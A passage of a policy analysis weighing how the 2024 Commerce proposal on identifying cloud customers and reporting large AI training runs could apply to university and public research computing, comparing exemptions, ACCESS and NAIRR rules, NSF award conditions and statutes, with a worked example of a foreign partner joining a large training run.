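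Kelly and Saade also advise against government agencies as standing members, because customers might see the consortium as a surveillance program and because constitutional limits on searches could apply. They don't discuss state universities, which are public bodies subject to those limits, so a consortium that included them would face the constitutional problem from the start. It could reduce the risk by sharing technical signs of an attack but not names or files.

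The proposal does not provide for a joint exemption. Each university would have to adopt its own program and apply separately, even if all of them started from the same template.

### Case-by-case findings

Commerce could write an exemption for public providers in other ways. The drafts below all lift the identification duties in sections 7.302 through 7.305 but still require the training reports. Their loopholes matter only for customers who are foreign or have a foreign beneficial owner, because the proposal already excuses other accounts.

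The existing text would produce individual decisions such as this one:

> The Secretary finds that Indiana University's abuse deterrence program for Jetstream2 follows security best practices, and exempts its accounts on that system from §§ 7.302 through 7.305.

Only providers whose applications succeeded would benefit. These would probably be the larger research clouds and national laboratories, since a small center may have nobody to prepare an application. If 250 universities applied, Commerce would have to consult four other officials about each one, for a total of 1,000 consultations. It had planned for only two employees to run the whole rule.

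The exemption would apply to the computer, regardless of who used it. A foreign company that paid for time on an exempt university's computer would therefore avoid the identity check, as academics would. This loophole would be fairly small, because the university would still monitor the account and Commerce could revoke the exemption if the computer became a commercial service.

### An exemption for research accounts

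The 2021 order lets Commerce exempt "any specific type of Account or lessee," so it could write a rule for research allocations wherever they are:

> Sections 7.302 through 7.305 do not apply to an account that a provider grants free of charge, after reviewing a written proposal, for research that the customer intends to publish.

Commerce would first have to change section 7.306. The order says the standards for an exemption "may" include a finding about security practices, but the proposal changes "may" to "will." That requirement doesn't suit an exemption for a type of account, because an account can't have a security program. The preamble would let a provider apply on behalf of a type of account, but the application procedure in section 7.306 covers only providers and their foreign resellers. Commerce could fix both problems by restoring "may" and writing the exemption into the rule,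 after consulting the other agencies once.

The exemption would cover allocations on Jetstream2 and Chameleon, as well as free, publishable work on the Frontier supercomputer. It would also cover research credits from Amazon or Google if the company reviewed proposals for them. It would not cover paid proprietary work on Frontier, or guests on Stanford's Sherlock cluster who needed only a professor's sponsorship, unless Stanford introduced a short application form for them.

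The main weakness of an exemption is that foreign partners could escape verification. A lead researcher could add one after the review, and a foreign university with its own allocation would go unverified. A spin-off could also keep using the allocation its founder won as a professor, long after anyone still planned to publish the results. Commerce could require the lead researcher to confirm the purpose and the list of users every year, and could limit the exemption to users whose home institution vouches for them. Those conditions would bring back some paperwork, but less than a full identification program would require.

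### An exclusion for universities and public bodies

A categorical exclusion would be the simplest to read:

> Sections 7.302 through 7.305 do not apply to an accredited public or nonprofit institution of higher education, or to a federal, state or local government agency.

The order's wording less clearly supports exempting a whole type of provider. It allows Commerce to exempt "any" provider and specific types of account, but it does not mention types of provider. Commerce could argue that the power to exempt any provider includes the power to exempt many at once. That seems reasonable, though an opponent could answer that the omission of "type" for providers was deliberate.

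Stanford, Indiana, the University of California and CloudBank would be exempt. The Empire AI consortium would not, because it is a separate nonprofit, not a university. The rule would also still cover UT-Battelle, the company that runs Frontier for the Department of Energy. This fits poorly with the aim of preventing hacking, because Indiana's Jetstream2, where a user can run a public server for months, would need no identity checks, while Frontier, where staff already know most of the users, would need them.

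The biggest loophole would be companies' use of university machines. An exempt university could sell computing time to foreign businesses without identifying them, which commercial providers could fairly call unequal treatment. CloudBank could also pass on a full Amazon server this way. If CloudBank held the account, Amazon's customer would be an American university, and nobody would have to verify the foreign researcher using the server. Commerce could narrow the exclusion to computing that a university provides "for its own research and teaching." The rule would then cover paid outside work, but use by a foreign partner in a joint project would still be exempt.

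### An exclusion below a computing limit

Commerce could instead ignore small accounts:

> Sections 7.302 through 7.305 do not apply to an account that cannot perform more than 10^23 operations in any 12-month period.

The limit equals about 28,000 hours on an H100 at its full 16-bit speed, or about three of the chips running all year. Most academic projects use much less. A project as large as Apertus 1.5, the Swiss language model, could use about 320 times the limit. A center could enforce the limit through its scheduler, without asking users what they were working on.

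This design would exempt the accounts hackers want, because a cheap virtual server performs far fewer than 10^23 operations in a year. A foreign partner could fine-tune a large open-weight model for cyberattacks using less than a thousandth of the limit. A company or spin-off that needed more computing could stay under the limit by splitting its work across several accounts, unless Commerce counted their usage together.

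The Internet Infrastructure Coalition suggests judging a service by its computing power and how likely it is to be misused. Using both criteria would improve the draft. An account could qualify for an exemption if it stayed under the computing limit and could not host a public website or make unrestricted connections to other computers. Many batch clusters could easily meet that test, but Jetstream2 could meet it only by restricting its users.

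### Three users under each design

The table assumes that the company and the spin-off have a foreign beneficial owner, and that Commerce adopted the drafts without the extra conditions.

| User | Case-by-case finding | Research accounts | Universities and public bodies | Computing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that pays for time on a university's machine | No identity check, but the university monitors the account | Check required | No check | Check only above the limit |
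| Spin-off that keeps using its founder's free allocation | No identity check, but monitoring | Check required, though the center may not notice | No check | Check only above the limit |
| Foreign university with a free allocation for open research | No identity check, but monitoring | No check | No check | Check only above the limit |

The research-account design looks most suitable for a national research cloud, because an account loses its exemption when the work turns commercial. The computing limit, with restrictions on outside connections, may be easier for a campus cluster that gives out computing time without formal proposals.

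Commerce could also keep the identification program but make it less demanding. The coalition proposes several safe harbors, steps that automatically count as compliance, for providers that may suspend customers for illegal use. Outside the mass market, a provider could treat anyone who certified that they were a U.S. person as one. It could also stop asking a foreign organization about its owners after two good-faith attempts at sign-up and further requests each year. An American center would then not have to keep asking the rector of a Brazilian university for a telephone number. But the coalition would also accept an American internet address as proof that a customer is a U.S. person, and an attacker in Shanghai can get one from a virtual private network in a few minutes.

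### Lessons from banking and export law

Bank rules already include exemptions for public bodies. A 1994 law required the Treasury Department to stop making banks report large cash transactions with federal, state and local agencies, according to a Treasury notice in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's archives. The resulting list of exempt customers is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions of exempt persons* (2014). The bank identification rule, *31 CFR 1020.100*, reuses part of that list, so a bank does not have to verify the identity of a city government that opens an account.

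The bank exemption is a limited precedent for universities because it only excuses banks from checking customers that are public bodies. It does not excuse public bodies that provide the service, so a state-owned bank could not use it to avoid checking its own customers. Copying the exemption would add very little to the cloud proposal, which already treats American public bodies as U.S. persons when they are customers. A city government also doesn't normally let outsiders use its bank account, whereas a university exists partly to share its equipment with researchers from elsewhere.

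A more useful provision in the bank rule lets a bank skip verifying an existing account holder if it reasonably believes it knows who they are. Commerce could give universities the same relief for their own employees and students. A university that checked a Brazilian student's passport when she enrolled would not have to verify her again when she applied for computing time from São Paulo. This would help a campus cluster more than Jetstream2, because most of Jetstream2's users come from other universities.

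Universities are familiar with export law's exclusion for fundamental research, which the government has generally left unrestricted since a 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan. The export regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A professor can discuss those results with a Chinese student without an export license.

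The publication test in the research-account draft comes from this exclusion. The test depends on the work, not the institution, so a university loses the protection when it agrees to keep a company's results secret. Frontier already distinguishes publishable work from proprietary work, so its staff would have little trouble applying the test.

The exclusion covers information, however, while a cloud account provides equipment. A university that ships a controlled chip abroad may need a license even if the laboratory receiving it publishes everything. An identity check also interferes with science much less than a ban on sharing results does, so the case for an exception is weaker. A center also can't easily tell whether a stranger intends to publish. A hacker would claim to, so the center would have to find out something about the person before it could believe them.

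## Equivalent duties through grants, allocation terms and statute

Public research computing centers in the United States already identify most of their users and ask some questions that the 2024 proposal doesn't include. But they don't have to tell the government about large AI training runs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) could require this through its grant terms without waiting for the Commerce Department, but those terms would bind only the centers it funds.

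### A test by function

Two sets of rules can do the same job with different paperwork. Under the 2024 proposal, a computing center would have to:

1. identify the user;
2. verify that identity;
3. notice a large training run;
4. report it to the government;
5. keep records;
6. submit to audit.

A center's own rules are equivalent if they achieve each of the proposal's purposes about as well as the proposal would. Two tests help to judge this. The first is whether staff could show who had used the machine if an investigator arrived six months after an attack. The second is whether an official would hear about a foreign partner's plan for a very large training run in time to ask questions. A center could pass the first test without ever asking for a credit card number, and still fail the second because nobody had to report anything to the government.

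If "customer" is read narrowly, the proposal would not require providers to verify foreign colleagues whom a lead researcher adds to a project. A public computing system that collects even those colleagues' names and employers already does more to identify them than the proposal would require.

### What ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot require

ACCESS, the national program that awards time on university supercomputers, allows researchers and educators based in the United States to lead projects if they belong to an eligible organization. Retired and self-employed researchers cannot lead or join projects. Every user, American or foreign, needs an email address that matches their institution, not a Gmail address. If any user's address does not match, the whole project cannot request more time.

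Colleagues abroad can join, but the lead researcher must have a substantive role and can't act as a proxy for them. ACCESS also excludes people connected with organizations or countries on five American lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

The lead researcher does most of the checking. Under the *ACCESS Acceptable Use Policy* (Withers, 2023), a lead who adds a user attests that the username belongs to the intended person. Each user accepts the policy when they create an ACCESS identity and again every 12 months. They may have only one account and may use the machines only for the project's stated goals.

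The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a newer program that gives researchers computing from federal agencies and private companies. Its pilot began in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* that all users must work through an organization physically based in the United States, though most of the machines do not require citizenship. Applicants list every team member, including students, and calculate how many GPU-hours they need.

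The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center tells its users that NAIRR applicants log in with an ORCID iD, a number that distinguishes researchers with similar names. Anyone can register for one, so it helps to identify an applicant but does not verify who they are.

| Function | 2024 proposal | ACCESS | NAIRR pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Name, address, payment, contact details and login addresses of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Institution and matching email address of every user | Name, title, institution and role of every team member |
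| Verify the identity | Documents or other methods that support a reasonable belief | Email address and the lead researcher's attestation | Link to an American organization, plus citizenship for a few machines |
| Notice a large run | Provider describes its detection tools to Commerce | Application describes the work, in more detail for larger requests | Application includes a detailed computing estimate |
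| Report it | To Commerce, within 15 days | Progress and final reports, but no special report on AI training | Progress reports, but no special report on AI training |
| Keep records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Registration data and logs, with no retention period in the use policy | Public list of lead researchers and their allocations |
| Submit to audit | Commerce can inspect the program or request an audit | NSF oversees the program through its award | NSF oversees the program with other agencies |

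NSF's oversight is stronger than the last row suggests. General federal grant rules usually require an organization to keep records of an award for three years after its final financial report and to let federal inspectors see them. That can be longer than the two years in the proposal. However, the rules cover records "pertinent" to the award, and it is unclear whether the record of a login from abroad qualifies.

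### Where public systems ask more

ACCESS requires everyone to give at least a short description of what they want the computer for, which the proposal would not require of foreign customers. It also publishes the lead researcher's name and institution with the project's title and abstract. A researcher who gets time for climate modeling and uses it to send spam has broken the rules whether or not anyone has established a crime, and the center can suspend them.

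Larger requests get more scrutiny. The smallest ACCESS projects need only an abstract, and CAEN's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*, a guide for engineers at the University of Michigan, says decisions on them often take less than 24 hours. The next size up needs one page, and the one after that needs three to five. Reviewers consider the largest requests twice a year and aim to review them as rigorously as equivalent NSF grant proposals. Basing scrutiny on size works well for AI training, which needs a lot of computing, but less well for hacking, which needs very little.

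ACCESS also excludes some people whom the proposal would allow. Beihang University in Beijing has been on the Entity List since 2001, so its professors cannot join an ACCESS project. The proposal would let an American center give Beihang an account after verifying the university's identity, unless another law or a special measure prohibited it.

The scope of these exclusions is unclear. The allocation policies say in one place that a collaborator must not be "listed," but a notice from ACCESS (2025) says users must not be "associated with" anything on the lists. One list consists of countries, including Iran. An Iranian doctoral student in Ohio is not on any list, but someone could argue that her citizenship associates her with a listed country. The proposal would treat her as a U.S. person. ACCESS could remove the doubt by defining "associated with" to mean currently employed or funded by.

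### Where they ask less

Public systems collect less personal information, partly on purpose. ACCESS's *Privacy Policy* requires users to provide only the information needed to tell people apart and protect the machines. Where possible, ACCESS avoids collecting information that someone could use for legal or financial harm. The proposal's list includes card numbers and home addresses, which both fit that description well.

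Missing ownership data is a bigger problem than missing payment data, which matters little when computing is free. ACCESS also accepts American companies that agree to publish their results, so a start-up with a large foreign investor could lead a project without naming the investor. The proposal would require the center to identify that investor.

The most serious gap is in verification. A matching email address shows only that someone can use a university mailbox. That person may be a graduate, since many universities let graduates keep their addresses for years, or a hacker who stole the password. Signing in through the home university would be a better check. Lead researchers can usually vouch for colleagues they have met, but they have no training in checking a stranger's documents.

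### Laboratories, campuses and an Australian cloud

Institutions sign a user agreement for Frontier, so Oak Ridge can question the institution as well as the user if something goes wrong. *NAIRR Program*, guidance from Argonne's computing facility (ALCF), limits NAIRR projects there to 12 months. Department of Energy laboratories also review foreign nationals before giving them access, and Dahan and colleagues tell NAIRR applicants that some restricted federal facilities need to know each team member's citizenship. These checks cover identity at least as well as the proposal would, but a laboratory would still need a rule on reporting training runs to Commerce.

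University centers have tightened their rules too. Since 6 January 2026, the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which serves researchers across the country, has required all users to have an approved affiliation and a matching email address. It deactivates accounts that use general email services such as gmail.com or qq.com. Guests on Stanford's Sherlock, which is closer to a campus cluster, need only a professor's sponsorship.

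Australia's national research cloud mainly checks the applicant. Its policy (Nectar Research Cloud, 2021) accepts requests only from people with a login from the Australian Access Federation, through which universities vouch for their members. A committee can investigate if it suspects an applicant is ineligible. Once a project is approved, foreign and industry partners can use it. Regional operators also award some time locally, and Nectar Research Cloud guidance leaves those decisions entirely to them. An Australian center may therefore know the applicant well but know very little about a foreign partner, which is also the main gap in the 2024 proposal.

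### Award conditions

A funding agency can attach duties to its awards. An NSF award includes general conditions and any special provisions the agency adds, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). NSF has long used such provisions for supercomputers. Its *General Programmatic Terms and Conditions* for an earlier supercomputing program required operators to get approval before replacing the people or partner organizations named in an award.

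A condition for large training runs might read:

> The awardee will require lead researchers to give 30 days' notice of any training run that is expected to exceed 10^24 operations and involves a person or institution outside the United States. The awardee will verify the identity of that person or institution, report the run to NSF before it begins, and keep the records for three years.

An H100 at its full 16-bit speed would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, so a center could ignore projects with smaller allocations. The condition would therefore affect very few researchers.

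Award conditions can take effect quickly. On 10 July 2025, NSF (2025) issued a research security notice based on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a presidential memorandum. NSF's explanation of the notice describes duties for institutions and senior researchers, such as training and keeping documents about their other funding. By 24 September, ACCESS (2025) had announced its email rule for ordinary users, citing NSF guidance, and TACC's rule followed in January. This took less than six months, while Commerce has still not finalized the rule it proposed in January 2024.

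NAIRR is a convenient place to add the duty. NSF has chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a new NAIRR operations center with TACC, and planned to spend up to $35 million on it over five years. The operations center will set security requirements for users and for the organizations that supply computing, so it could write one notice rule that covers many machines. It would depend on the machines' operators to enforce the rule, because it will not own or run the machines itself.

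The main weakness of award conditions is that they cover only what the award funds, so a university that buys a cluster with its own money has not accepted any conditions for it. The Department of Energy would need separate terms for its laboratories, and a state pool such as Empire AI would be covered only if it took a federal grant. More state pools may soon do so. According to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026), NSF will initially support 10 regional hubs and encourage them to connect with national AI resources. NSF expects state and local governments to be among the partners.

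New terms can also be slow to reach existing awards. NSF's *Revision of the Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms* (2026) applies new terms for major facilities to agreements signed from 31 July 2026, and to older agreements only when NSF amends their funding. If NSF introduced a training notice requirement the same way, it might not apply for years to a center that needed no new money.

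An agency can also drop a condition as easily as it adds one. UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* describes a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that would have required institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research money to certify a security program. NIH withdrew the notice, as the title of its *Recission Notice re: Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* shows.

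NSF would face some legal limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal money for states must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. A training notice requirement is much more closely related to a grant for AI chips than to a chemistry grant to the same university. NSF would probably also need approval from the White House budget office, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires it when an agency asks ten or more organizations the same questions.

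### Terms of use

A center can put the same duty in the terms its users accept. The duty would rest on contract, so the center needs no permission from Commerce or Congress. Because ACCESS users accept the policy again every year, a new clause would reach all of them within 12 months.

Terms of use can also solve a privacy problem that the proposal leaves open. The Stored Communications Act, which may bar some training reports, makes an exception when the customer consents. The current ACCESS terms let the program share registration data and logs with cooperating organizations for purposes such as security, but that permission doesn't clearly cover a report to Commerce. Applications are also confidential. NSF staff can read them, but ACCESS needs the lead researcher's permission to show them to anyone outside a short list of groups. A clause consenting to training reports would deal with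 both restrictions if it covered the added users as well as the lead researcher.

Terms of use are hard to enforce. A center can suspend an account, but it cannot fine anyone, and a hacker will accept any terms. Unless a funding agency checks, no outsider verifies that the center enforces its own rules. Terms of use therefore work best when an award condition requires the center to have them.

### A notice from the lead researcher

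The lead researcher is usually the first person to know that a project will train a large model and involve a foreign partner. The researcher could report the planned number of operations, the dates, the partners and who will keep the finished model on a short form. This would take little extra work for a NAIRR project, because the application already includes the GPU-hours.

The center could collect the form when researchers already have to report. ACCESS gives small and medium projects half of their credits at first and requires a progress report before releasing the rest. The largest projects report when they apply for renewal, usually after a year, and must describe any changes from the original plan. A month-long training run could finish well before then, so these projects would need to give notice when their plans change.

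A notice would have legal force only through the award or the terms of use. It also depends on researchers answering honestly, although lying on a form that goes to a federal agency can be a crime. An honest researcher could still fail to realize that a project crosses the threshold. For example, they might not know whether to count the computing that went into a downloaded model, so the form should ask for that figure separately.

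### State and federal statutes

A state that founds a public computing pool can write identity checks into the law that creates it. California considered a much broader requirement in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required operators of very large clusters to identify customers of any nationality who used enough computing to train one of the largest models, to ask about their business purpose, and to be able to shut the training down.

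Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without those checks. It provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud that would belong to the University of California if possible. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and must recommend how to choose users and projects, so it would be a natural place to propose a training notice. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

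States have broad control over their own computers, but they have much less control over foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A state law that singled out users from certain countries could face a similar challenge. A law that required notice of every large training run, whoever the partners were, would be less vulnerable.

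Congress could impose the same duty on every public center, regardless of who paid for its computers, and settle what a center may tell the government about its users. As introduced in 2025, the CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law and have its operator set minimum security requirements for users. NSF has already given its operations center much the same task, so the bill's main effect on identity checks would be to make that arrangement harder to undo. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

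### A foreign partner in a 10^25-operation run

Suppose an American university operates a machine with 4,000 AI chips that it bought with an NSF award. Approved projects can reserve whole servers, so the university would clearly be a provider under the 2024 proposal. A professor in Michigan wants to use the machine to train an open language model with 10^25 operations. If each chip peaks at 2,500 trillion operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that, the run will occupy the entire machine for about 29 days.

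Few academic machines could do this today. The largest group of H100-class chips that Dahan and colleagues list for the NAIRR pilot is the 608 on TACC's Vista. Those chips would need about 16 months, but NAIRR projects must finish within 12.

The professor applies to ACCESS during the application window, which CAEN lists as 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027, and receives computing time on 1 April. On 1 May, a research institute in Munich joins the project. It brings a large collection of German text, and the professor adds four of its engineers as users. Training runs from 1 June to 30 June.

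Some people learn about the run whichever rules apply. The reviewers see the computing plan in the application, and ACCESS, NSF and the center's representative can read it too. In May, the engineers register with their institute addresses, and the professor must make sure neither they nor the institute is on a restricted list. CAEN notes that users need a separate account at each site, so the center also receives their names.

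The table shows what each route would add. It assumes the narrow reading of "customer" and the draft award condition above.

| Date in 2027 | 2024 proposal | 2024 proposal, with the center exempt | Award condition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 April | Center confirms that the professor is a U.S. person | No check | No new check |
| 2 May | Nothing | Nothing | Center receives the professor's notice and starts to verify the institute |
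| 16 May | Commerce receives a report if the threshold is 10^25 or lower | The same | Nothing |
| By 31 May | Nothing | Nothing | NSF receives a report |
| 30 June, when the run ends | Commerce still knows nothing if the threshold is 10^26 | The same | NSF has known about the run for at least a month |

The threshold matters most under the proposal. This run is a tenth of the interim figure in Biden's order, so if the threshold were set at that figure, Commerce would never receive a report. If it were 10^25, the center would have 15 days from 1 May to report, because it had read the computing plan and could see that a foreign partner had joined. The center might still argue that an American professor's project was not a transaction "for" the institute. Before reporting, it would have to ask Munich for contact details and a history of security incidents.

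The exemption has almost no effect in this case, because it only excuses the center from checking the professor, whom the center already knows, and doesn't change the reporting duty. The center would use its abuse deterrence program to look for attacks, which a planned training run doesn't resemble. If the institute had its own agreement with the center, the center would have to verify the institute as a foreign customer unless the exemption applied.

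The award condition gives the government the earliest guaranteed notice, but it can delay the research. If the institute had joined on 20 May, training could not have started before 19 June. A center could shorten the wait for partners it had already verified.

The condition would also fail more easily if the professor said nothing. The center would probably notice, since a project that reserves all 4,000 chips for a month needs help from its staff. But NSF would learn of the run only if the center reported it, and Commerce would learn of it only if NSF had agreed to share such reports. If the professor moved the project to a pool with no federal money, the condition would not apply.
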